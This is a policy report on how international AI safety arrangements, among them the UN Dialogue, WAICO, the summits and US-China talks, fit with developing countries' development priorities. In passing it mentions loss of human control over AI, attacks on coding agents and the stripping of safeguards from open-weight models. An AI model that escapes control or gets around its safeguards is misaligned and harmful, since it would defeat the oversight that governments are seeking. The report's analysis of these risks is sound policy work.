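# International cooperation on AI safety that respects national development priorities

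## Why can cooperation on AI safety clash with a country's plans for development?

Governments cooperate on AI safety to prevent serious harm that artificial intelligence could do across borders. This includes sharing methods for testing AI systems, warning each other when something goes wrong, and agreeing on what developers may release. Most of these governments also want AI to raise incomes and improve public services at home. Both aims depend on the same models and chips, and often the same few officials, so a rule that serves one can obstruct the other. For example, a restriction that keeps a dangerous model from criminals may also prevent hospitals from using it.

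The tension between AI safety and development was clear at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, by the UN's count. Ministers from poorer countries mostly accepted that AI can be dangerous, but many spent much of their three minutes of speaking time on data centres, skills and money.

### The basic terms

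Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Dialogue that the computing power, data and talent behind such systems are concentrated in a few companies and countries. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic and unofficial transcript of the opening day, contains his speech and those of the ministers.

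AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI, whether from misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. The UN's scientific panel on AI, a body of 40 independent experts, warned in June 2026 that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UN Geneva's *AI Governance*. Diplomats often use the term more loosely. Guterres, for example, moved within a few sentences from common baselines for frontier systems to protecting children from chatbots. Two governments that call for "safe AI" may therefore want quite different things.

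Compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is very unevenly spread. Saudi Arabia's communications minister said, without giving a source, that two countries hold 90 per cent of it.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. A country with no AI company of its own can run such a model on its own machines and adapt it to a local language without depending on a foreign supplier. This openness worries safety researchers because people who download the model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall their copies.

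Capacity building means the training, money, tools and institutions that let a country carry out a task itself, not just access the result. At the Dialogue, a speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity, illustrated the difference with a health ministry in a low-income country that runs a diagnostic model on a grant. If the model is foreign and hosted on a foreign cloud, he argued, the donor has paid for access, and the ministry may be unable to run the system once the grant ends.

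Verification means checking, with evidence, that a party does what it has promised. A government can learn how a model behaves by testing it, but it would use verification to confirm that the developer ran the tests it had promised, and ran them on the model it then released.

"Protocol" has two senses in discussions of AI agreements. In international law, a protocol is a treaty text, often one that adds duties to an earlier treaty, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did to protect the ozone layer. In a laboratory or control room, a protocol is a working procedure that sets out who calls whom, within how many hours, and with what information. States can adopt such a procedure without a treaty, and officials may not know what to do when they have to act if a treaty lacks one.

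### What developing countries ask for

Two groups spoke for large numbers of developing countries (those with low or middle incomes). The larger is the Group of 77 and China, a UN coalition of more than 130 states. In its statement to the Dialogue, which Uruguay delivered, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked that international cooperation permanently include capacity building that reaches universities and regulators and goes beyond one-off courses. It also asked for voluntary funding for this work, a Dialogue that leads to actual partnerships, and better coordination among UN bodies. Throughout, it insisted on "policy space", a government's freedom to choose its own laws and economic strategy.

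Near the end of the statement, the Group recognised the importance of safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight and accountability, but added that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can carry them out. This reads more like an opening position on who should pay for safety rules than a rejection of them.

The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, for which Zambia spoke, was more specific about safety and more pointed. It asked for a common framework for safety cooperation and for countries to share risk assessment tools and safety testing data. It also claimed an equal right for every country to design, develop and use AI, sought help with building data centres, and urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that breach international law, a phrase developing countries commonly use to criticise sanctions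 and trade restrictions. China plays a large part in the group. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, reported that the group had held three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states, and that China and Zambia would carry its work forward. China is also a major supplier of AI, and its industry minister told the Dialogue that Chinese open-source models had made adoption cheaper. A call for open technology suits both China as a seller and Zambia as a user, so the group's text may not purely reflect what poorer countries need.

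Group statements also hide wide differences among the members, as three speeches in the United Nations transcript of the opening day show. The prime minister of Eswatini, a small kingdom in southern Africa, said that voluntary principles "are not enough" and called for enforceable law, with rules that outsiders can audit and remedies for people whom AI harms. Cambodia's minister said that governance should enable AI's potential and "not constrain it", and should grow stricter only as the actual risk grows. Yet he also asked for cooperation on monitoring incidents, so that countries can learn from each other's failures. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister spoke mainly about what his country is building. It has launched what he called the two largest supercomputer clusters in its region and plans a data centre site of at least one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

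An agreement that pleased one of the three could easily disappoint another. Eswatini has little to lose from strict duties on developers, because it hosts almost none. Kazakhstan would have to consider how such duties might affect the customers of its data centres. A single government may also take different positions when it speaks for a group and when it speaks for itself. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) observes that the Group of 77 statement contains no reference to human rights, although Uruguay, which read it out, called in its national statement for AI grounded in human rights law.

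The preference for capacity building also appeared in written comments. Before the Dialogue, its organisers invited anyone to comment and received more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group of respondents to put capacity building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This is a press release from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, which helped run the Dialogue's secretariat.

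The submissions answered an open call, as IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes, so the respondents selected themselves and are not a representative sample of governments, companies or citizens. Organisations with paid policy staff find it easier to reply. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies with an office in Washington, used its submission to ask that industry take part on an equal footing with governments. Respondents could tick up to four themes from a list, as the reply of the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich economies, shows. The form therefore recorded which themes they cared about, but not what they would give up for them. Safety appeared on the list as "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", a heading broad enough to cover almost any concern.

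The result also does not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. ITU's category of "governments" does not separate the two, and some of the firmest demands for limits came from the poorer side. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the Global South Alliance, a civil society network, called for the meeting to agree on "AI red lines", uses of AI that no country should accept. A finance or digital ministry in a developing country may disagree more with a local rights organisation than with its counterpart in Europe.

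### How safety rules can cost development

The most obvious source of conflict is the cost of compliance, which includes the tests, documents and legal advice that a rule requires. Much of this cost is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms. If an audit costs $100,000, a company with a million customers pays ten cents per customer, while a company with a thousand pays $100. The head of a technology park in Kyrgyzstan told the Dialogue that his team had trained an open-source speech model in six hours on eight processors, and that it now works in more than 15 languages, including Kyrgyz. At ordinary rental prices of a few dollars per processor-hour, those 48 processor-hours would cost a few hundred dollars at most, excluding salaries and data collection. Almost any formal safety assessment would cost more than that. A rule that applied only to frontier models would exempt such a project,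 so the cost of compliance depends heavily on where lawmakers set the threshold. It also depends on whether countries agree on their rules. Guterres warned that a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and "protects no one", and a small firm might be better off with one common standard than with ten national ones.

Losing access to technology can do more damage, because a country cannot make up for it by working harder. According to the founder of Amini, a company that works with the government of Barbados, the country has digitised millions of official records and can use frontier-level AI on them without sending the data abroad, because the system runs on government-controlled infrastructure. This requires a model that can run locally, which usually means an open-weight one. If an international agreement stopped developers from publishing the weights of their strongest models, a country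 in this position would keep the models it had downloaded but fall behind from then on. Export controls on chips can also shut a country out. People who use online services depend on decisions made abroad too. Third World Network cites an analysis by the think-tank RAND in which American services received about 93 per cent of visits to the major language-model sites in August 2025. The figure is more than a year old and excludes models that people run themselves, but it suggests how far one country's release policy could determine what people elsewhere can use.

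Safety rules can also close export markets. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and it treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, a firm in Nairobi that wants to sell such software in Spain will need technical documentation, a risk management system, a conformity assessment and an authorised representative in the Union, whatever Kenyan law requires. A competitor in Madrid faces most of the same duties, but it has lawyers and assessors nearby. Developing countries cannot easily object, because the Group of Friends itself said that suppliers should comply with the laws of the countries where people use their technology. It was presumably thinking of American or European suppliers in Africa and Asia, but the principle also applies to a Kenyan exporter.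 Kenya's minister suggested a way to soften the effect when he described interoperability, the ability of different national rules to work together, as a common baseline for safety without uniform laws.

The fourth burden is on officials' time, which budgets rarely show. A safety agreement might oblige a government to answer warnings from abroad, examine test results and file reports, all of which takes people who understand AI. Kenya runs 22,000 government services for 13 million users on a single digital platform, and it hopes to train 20,000 public officers in AI governance by 2027. Until that training takes effect, the officials a treaty secretariat would need to contact are likely to be the ones who keep the services running. Diplomacy already takes up their time. A government that wished to attend the main meetings after the Dialogue would have sent people to Shanghai within a fortnight,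 and would need to send them to New York in May 2027 and back to Geneva in June. In April 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) asked for travel support so that developing countries could take part in the Dialogue itself. Lesotho proposed to save on staff by leaving AI to the regulators that already oversee each sector, which avoids creating a new agency but still requires someone at each regulator to learn about AI.

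### How unsafe systems set development back

All four costs depend on a doubtful assumption, that a country without safety rules gets the benefits of AI undisturbed. The countries that have digitised fastest have the most to lose from disruption. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister said that 92 per cent of public services there are online and 90 per cent of transactions are cashless. A fault or an attack that stopped payments would stop most buying and selling. In 2022, ransomware gangs disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems and then forced its public health service to shut down digital records. Those attacks did not depend on AI, so they show how much damage insecure systems permit but not how often AI will cause it. But the scientific panel's working group on security told the Dialogue that AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, give attackers many new ways in. It cited studies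 in which attacks on coding agents already in use succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time.

Health services face the less obvious risk that a model will work well where its developers tested it but badly in the clinics that use it. The same working group said that gaps in local data make it very hard to predict how models will fail in the Global South. Yi Zeng, a Chinese professor who spoke on a later panel, said that language models scored about 98 per cent when his team tested them on agreed ethical principles, but 58 per cent when the team asked each question in 100 different ways. He gave no details of the method, and the experiment concerned ethics, not medicine. Still, a nurse who types in a second language and uses local names for symptoms also words her questions differently, and a ministry that relied on the developer's published score would not know how well the model worked for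 her.

Public trust is harder to measure, but governments at the Dialogue raised it repeatedly. Cambodia's minister said that meaningful adoption requires it. People who have lost money to a scam that used a cloned voice have reason to avoid the real service afterwards. The panel's working group on information reported that 38 countries documented AI impersonations of public officials in 2024, and that only a few wealthy nations and institutions had the capacity to respond.

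Most governments in Geneva said that safety is part of development, but the two can still conflict. A ministry pays for compliance and staff now, from its own budget, while the harm it avoids is uncertain and may never appear. Most of the danger from frontier AI also comes from systems built in other countries, and a strict law in Lesotho or Cambodia would do little to change how a company in California or Hangzhou trains its models. Kenya's minister complained of countries that remain consumers of technology they did not shape "while bearing risks and harms they did not create". For a government in that position, assigning scarce officials to frontier safety makes sense mainly if the countries that host the developers accept duties too.

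## Which international arrangements exist, and what do they bind countries to do?

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force obliges the United States or China, home to most of the leading developers, to test a frontier model before release or to tell other governments when one causes harm. The existing arrangements are conferences, expert bodies, declarations and organisations, most of them less than four years old. Nearly all call for talks between governments, and a few call for sharing methods or guarding technology. Only the Council of Europe's convention sets out detailed legal duties on how governments handle AI, and most developing countries cannot yet join it.

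The names of these texts can mislead readers about how far they bind countries. A declaration records what governments intend, and a government that ignores it breaks no law, though its reputation may suffer. A treaty creates legal duties, but usually in stages. A government that signs approves the text and promises not to undermine its purpose. It takes on the full duties only when it has ratified the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and enough other states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. A treaty with dozens of signatures may therefore not yet hold anyone to its full duties. Even in force, it may require very little, because a legal duty to "promote cooperation" is hard to breach.

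### The United Nations panel and dialogue

General Assembly resolution 79/325, which member states adopted without a vote in August 2025, created both the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. All 193 UN members may attend the Dialogue, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The resolution commits the UN to organise the meetings, but it does not oblige governments to act on what they hear there. It also limits both bodies to non-military AI.

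The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel must deliver a yearly summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger and the known ways of reducing it but may not tell governments which to choose. It works from existing research and has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results, so it has no means of discovering a worrying result that a developer keeps to itself.

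The UN panel's preliminary report, published in June 2026, included the warning about catastrophic harm. Its working groups then briefed ministers in Geneva on attacks against AI agents and the shortage of local data. A health ministry in a small country could not have commissioned such a survey itself. However, the panel's standing is weak with the United States, the largest AI power. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

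Capacity building is one of the Dialogue's themes, but the resolution provides no funding for it and only invites contributions. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so delegations do not have to negotiate a common text. This format makes it easy for so many delegations to attend, but it also means that none of them has to make concessions.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

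A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether by design or by accident. The signatories included China, the United States, Brazil, India and Kenya. The meeting also commissioned a scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*, which a team led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since updated. The report remains the summits' most substantial publication and is free to read.

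At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies went further than governments. Sixteen AI developers, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, promised to define in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is the closest the summits have come to a rule about frontier AI. But it is voluntary, and each company sets its own threshold, so a company can comply by setting a high one.

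At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts emphasized "action" rather than safety, which had been the British hosts' focus. The closing statement dealt largely with access, jobs and energy use, bringing developing countries' priorities into the summits. About 60 countries endorsed it, including Brazil, China, India and Kenya, but the United Kingdom and the United States refused. The summits therefore lost, for the time being, the support of the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

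The United States rejoined the endorsing countries at the New Delhi summit of February 2026. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, again including China and the United Kingdom. The declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) states that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. Trust and safety is one theme among its seven "chakras", or pillars, of cooperation, which also include human capital and wider access for social empowerment. Its practical measures are voluntary and include a shared online collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI and a charter on widening access to AI. At the summit, Guterres asked for a global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion, but the declaration did not create one.

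The companies' promises moved in the same direction. In New Delhi, leading developers agreed to publish aggregated statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in more languages. A nurse who types in Swahili may gain more from the testing promise than from anything the companies offered in Seoul, but that promise does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

Over the four summits, membership roughly tripled while the safety content shrank. The sequence does not fit well with the explanation that poorer countries diluted the agenda, because Brazil, India and Kenya had accepted Bletchley's strong language about catastrophe, and the governments that declined to sign the summit statement in Paris were rich ones. Host governments also had their own reasons to advertise investment. Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the emphasis could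 shift again because each host writes its own agenda.

### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI systems and studies their risks. In November 2024, ten members formed a network of these institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

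The network has a mission statement but no treaty. Its members are not obliged to test any particular model, share their findings or warn one another, and they have no power over companies beyond what their national laws give them. They do technical work, comparing methods, running joint tests and publishing some of the results. These publications may be more useful to a small regulator than a declaration, because they explain how to word a test, score the answers and avoid mistaking a translation error for a safety failure.

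The network's mission statement says that countries at all stages of development should share the benefits of AI, but it provides no fund for this. Kenya was the only developing country among the founders. The network includes most of the governments that can examine American models closely, but it does not include China, whose government is best placed to examine Chinese models.

### The Council of Europe's convention

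The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first treaty with binding duties on AI in general. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel signed on the first day. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, it did not yet have enough ratifications.

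A state that ratifies must make sure public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights and democratic processes. It must require them to assess risks repeatedly over a system's life, keep records that let an affected person challenge a decision, and provide a remedy. It must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. It must also name an independent oversight body and, within two years of joining, report to the other parties.

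These duties are firmer than anything the summits produced, but they apply to frontier AI only in limited ways. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly exempts research and development before release. A party may either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks by "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing. A government could meet its obligations through a careful law on welfare algorithms while requiring very little of the companies that train the largest models.

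The convention is also limited by its membership. Eleven countries from outside the Council helped negotiate the text and may sign it, among them Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. No African country took part. Kenya, Brazil or India would have to wait until the convention is in force and then receive an invitation, to which all existing parties must agree. The preamble, which appears in Finnish in the Council of Europe's *Tekoälyä ja ihmisoikeuksia, demokratiaa ja oikeusvaltioperiaatetta koskeva Euroopan neuvoston puiteyleissopimus*, mentions extending cooperation to other states that share the same values. Parties are to help states outside the convention follow its terms where appropriate, but the text does not specify who pays, and it offers little money or computing equipment to governments that put development first.

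### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China answered that demand more directly. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese government had proposed a year earlier. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Xi Jinping, China's president, presented WAICO the next day as a response to the call of the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023 and said that every nation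 needs a seat at the table.

Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, published on a site better known for cars, lists all the first signatories. The list includes the five countries besides China that Xinhua named, and the six former Soviet states named in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of that region's communications authorities. Ten of the 29 are African, including Kenya, South Africa, Ethiopia and Zambia. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia also signed, but India and all members of the G7 and the European Union are absent. Eswatini, whose prime minister had asked in Geneva for enforceable law, is also missing, which is unsurprising because it recognises Taiwan.

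Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Togo, signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 30 and 31 July, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a report by the Beijing news site 千龙网. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than the total from the two rounds of signatures.

WAICO was not yet operating in early November, nearly four months after the agreement was signed. On 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and that this showed its commitment to the preparations. He described the start of the organisation's work as still to come, according to the business outlet Yicai's report *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). For the other signatories, the agreement was at that point mainly a statement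 of intent, though it had a legal framework.

WAICO's role is clearer on development than on safety. The agreement sets out the organisation's purposes, functions, structure, membership and decision-making process. Its first priority will be capacity building through training, joint research and technical cooperation, according to 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a reprint of a report by China's state broadcaster. It is also to match countries that need AI services with those that supply them, and to support open-source development. A third task is to support the UN's role and its development goals. RCC adds harmonising technical standards and making AI systems interoperable.

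Through WAICO's matching of supply and demand, a ministry in Lusaka or Vientiane could request a translation system or a crop-disease model, and Chinese companies would be well placed to supply it. Both sides can gain from this, but a country that adopts one supplier's technical standards early may find it expensive to switch later. It would do well to find out who writes WAICO's standards before building on them.

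The founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Kazakhstan's summary of the draft, in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, mentions common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only. None of the official summaries mentions a duty to test models, admit inspectors or report incidents. According to the state broadcaster's report, membership will not unnecessarily limit a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

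This assurance is probably a large part of the appeal, since its wording closely matches the demand for policy space. It also applies to China, whose companies release some of the strongest open-weight models. Unless members add duties later, WAICO will spread the use of AI without having any say over how China, its largest member, builds it. International organisations sometimes become stricter over time, though, and shared standards could one day include tests for dangerous capabilities. Governments outside China had only a limited view of the text before the signing. Kazakhstan put the draft on its website for public comment until 15 July, the day before ministers signed.

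### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with a handful of allies, centred on the supply of chips, minerals, energy and data centres. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow within about a week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

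The declaration reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) is worded as a political statement and needs no ratification. Its signatories "declare our common understanding" that protecting certain technologies and infrastructure is essential to economic security, and they resolve to set up working groups. The declaration's five proposals include policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, and security and resilience.

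The signatories' security commitments are to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks on which AI depends, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. Preventing the theft of a model's weights reduces the risk of misuse, but not the risk that the model's rightful owner releases it too early or loses control of it.

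The declaration offers the prospect of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but only partners can count on it. India is the only signatory below the high-income level, and it is also a very large market that wants to expand its chip industry. The poorest countries have no role in the arrangement except as possible suppliers of minerals. China's foreign ministry objected to what it called closed and exclusive groupings. The complaint is self-interested, since the declaration's phrases about coercion and "non-market policies" are plainly aimed at China, but countries that were not invited could make the same complaint.

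### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

International arrangements can do little about frontier AI without the United States and China, which have discussed it only intermittently. Their officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the statement in their official accounts.

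In Washington in September 2026, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both points in a brief account. The two sides also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

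The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry politely avoided adopting it, replying that it "respects the US side's wording" in a statement quoted by Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Because the two governments described even an agreement about a name so differently, one side's account of a more important agreement needs support from the other.

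A channel between the United States and China for AI incidents needs contact points, a definition of an incident and an understanding of how soon one side should call the other. None of these was in working order in mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but officials still relied on direct contact between senior figures, according to a VOA summary of Reuters reporting. Bessent said then that the two sides would use their next meeting to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

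That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the market news site BigGo Finance, reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not explain what they are. A narrower account is better attested. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

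The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as cited by Rediff, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it records Xi's proposal and does not mention a common rule for armed forces. The safest reading is that the leaders shared a general view about human control, which Washington has described as an agreement.

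Even on Bessent's account, much depends on what "major" means. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets that a system drew up in a minute has taken part in the decision, at least formally. A defensive system that shoots down missiles has to act faster than anyone can approve, and neither government is likely to give such systems up. Still, the understanding covers a field that the UN bodies, WAICO and the Council of Europe's convention all leave out. If the two governments wrote it down and defined its terms, it would fill that gap.

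The dialogue between the United States and China offers other countries nothing directly. If a fault in an American model disrupted payments in Nairobi, it would not oblige anyone to notify Kenya, and its development provisions consist of a promise to discuss "benefits". The dialogue has not slowed the rivalry either. CBS News reported that after the September summit Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, with a lead of a year or more, "I'm not looking to open it up". Bessent said in his interview about Shenzhen that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

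Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, which the United States is hosting near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Mint reports that in September each promised to support the other's turn as host. The G20 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia, the European Union and the African Union, so it could extend a US-China understanding to a wider group. But its communiqués are not binding, and the American presidency chose lighter regulation, energy supply and new technology as its themes. The host also controls invitations, and Trump said in late 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, a G20 member that has since signed WAICO's founding agreement.

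### How countries combine their memberships

The membership lists show that governments can still take part in both camps, and Kenya has gone furthest. It signed the Bletchley declaration, endorsed the Paris statement, helped found the network of institutes with the United States and its allies, and signed WAICO's agreement in Shanghai. It is the only founding member of the network among WAICO's known signatories. Its officials can learn how to test models from the network, and can expect training and help with open-source systems from WAICO. If the two groups later recommend different standards, Kenya will have heard each group's reasons.

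Brazil, a G20 member, signed at Bletchley and Paris and then joined WAICO. Its economy is large enough that each side would like its support. As a founding member of WAICO, it can influence the organization's budget, voting rules and standards while they are still open. Brazil is not a founding member of the institutes' network, so its access to the network's unpublished work depends on separate contacts with members.

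India, by contrast, hosted the New Delhi summit and joined Pax Silica in the same week, then signed the San Francisco Declaration nine months later. It has stayed out of WAICO, but it can speak through the Group of 77 at the UN, as Kenya and Brazil can. It seeks industrial gains: chips, investment and a place in supply chains that companies want to move away from China. It can also present itself to its American partners as a voice for poorer countries, and to those countries as a participant in decisions about chips.

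Most of these benefits have not yet arrived. WAICO has yet to begin work, and the San Francisco signatories had only proposed their working groups when they signed. The Group of Friends' workshops in China are among the few that officials have already received.

Countries can belong to several arrangements because each imposes few obligations that could conflict with the others. The newest groups may be ending that freedom. None of the 37 countries that the reports identify as WAICO signatories signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Chance could explain part of this, since Pax Silica is small and its members are mostly American allies. But the groups' aims also differ. Pax Silica's members want to keep sensitive technology from rivals, while members of WAICO, which China hosts, want to spread technology and harmonise standards. A country that used imported American chips in a joint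 WAICO project might have to justify that to the US government, whatever China has promised about members' freedom to work with others.

The table sets out the arrangements by membership, legal force, safety duties, development provisions and publications.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | Legal force | Safety duties | Development provisions | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members may attend the Dialogue; 40 experts sit on the panel | General Assembly resolution; operating, with no binding duties on governments | None; civilian AI only | Capacity building is a theme; voluntary funding | Annual scientific summary; co-chairs' summary |
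| Summits, Bletchley to New Delhi | From 28 countries and the EU in 2023 to more than 80 countries and organisations in 2026 | Political declarations | Voluntary promises by companies | Shared tools and a charter on access; no fund | Declarations; *International AI Safety Report* |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, Kenya the only developing country | Mission statement; operating | None; members cooperate on testing | A stated aim, without a fund | Methods and some joint test results |
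| Council of Europe convention | Council members, the EU and 11 other states may sign; others need an invitation | Treaty; not in force at the end of 2025 | Risk assessment, oversight and remedies, mainly in the public sector; defence excluded | Help for outsiders "as appropriate" | Parties report to one another |
| WAICO | 38 founding members by China's count | Treaty; China ratified first; not yet at work in early November 2026 | General aims; no known duty to test or report | Training, joint research, open source, matching of suppliers and users | Official summaries; Kazakhstan posted a draft |
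| San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners at signing | Political declaration | Cooperation against theft and smuggling; none on releasing models | Access and investment among partners | The declaration |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two countries | Political understanding; channel not working in mid-November 2026 | Intention to warn of incidents; human role in military decisions, on the US account | None for other countries | Each government's own account |

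## Does AI safety need every country, or only the few that build the strongest systems?

International talks on AI range from the UN's Global Dialogue, which is open to 193 countries, to the channel between the United States and China. How many countries AI safety needs depends largely on the danger. Few countries host companies that can train the most capable models, so an agreement among those few could cover most decisions about training and release. But a criminal can misuse a finished model from almost anywhere, and a developer can rent computers in a country that has not joined the agreement.

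### The case for a small agreement

The case for involving only a few countries rests on the premise that few states host frontier developers. The evidence for this is good. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) placed the forefront of research in a few states and described the supply chain for AI chips as highly concentrated. An agreement between the United States and China alone would still cover most of the leading developers. However, Trager and colleagues also observed that knowledge of how to build frontier systems was spreading, and called the future distribution of capabilities uncertain. The premise therefore supports an agreement for the next few years better than a permanent one.

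A second premise is that few parties negotiate faster than many. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told a Geneva audience in July 2026 that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). But small numbers do not guarantee speed. The United States and China were negotiating only with each other, yet their incident channel was still not working two and a half years after their first formal talks on AI. China took only a year to get from proposing WAICO to an agreement with 29 signatories, though that agreement requires much less of them. Rivalry and how much an agreement requires seem to matter at least as much as the number of parties.

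Whether universal forums give many states a veto depends partly on law. The General Assembly decides by majority, as its vote on the scientific panel showed, but only a treaty could bind governments. Negotiators who want everyone to accept a treaty usually work by consensus, which lets a few unwilling delegations weaken it, but those delegations cannot stop the others from signing a stricter treaty among themselves. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said in Geneva that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate. This is his judgement of conditions in 2026, which could change.

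### The case for broad membership

Supporters of broad membership point out that misuse can start anywhere. It is well established that using a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Trager and colleagues argue, firms and states around the world can run even advanced systems once they have access. A gang can send AI-written phishing messages to any country, and someone could release a pathogen far from where software helped design it. How much AI adds to the abilities of such people is harder to measure and varies with the type of attack.

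Open-weight models strengthen the argument for focusing on the few countries that build the strongest systems. No treaty can control what happens after a model is published, even if every country signs it. Governments can still act before publication, and for the strongest models, the decision to publish is made in very few countries. Wide membership helps mainly after publication, when countries need to investigate crimes, protect hospitals and banks, and warn other governments.

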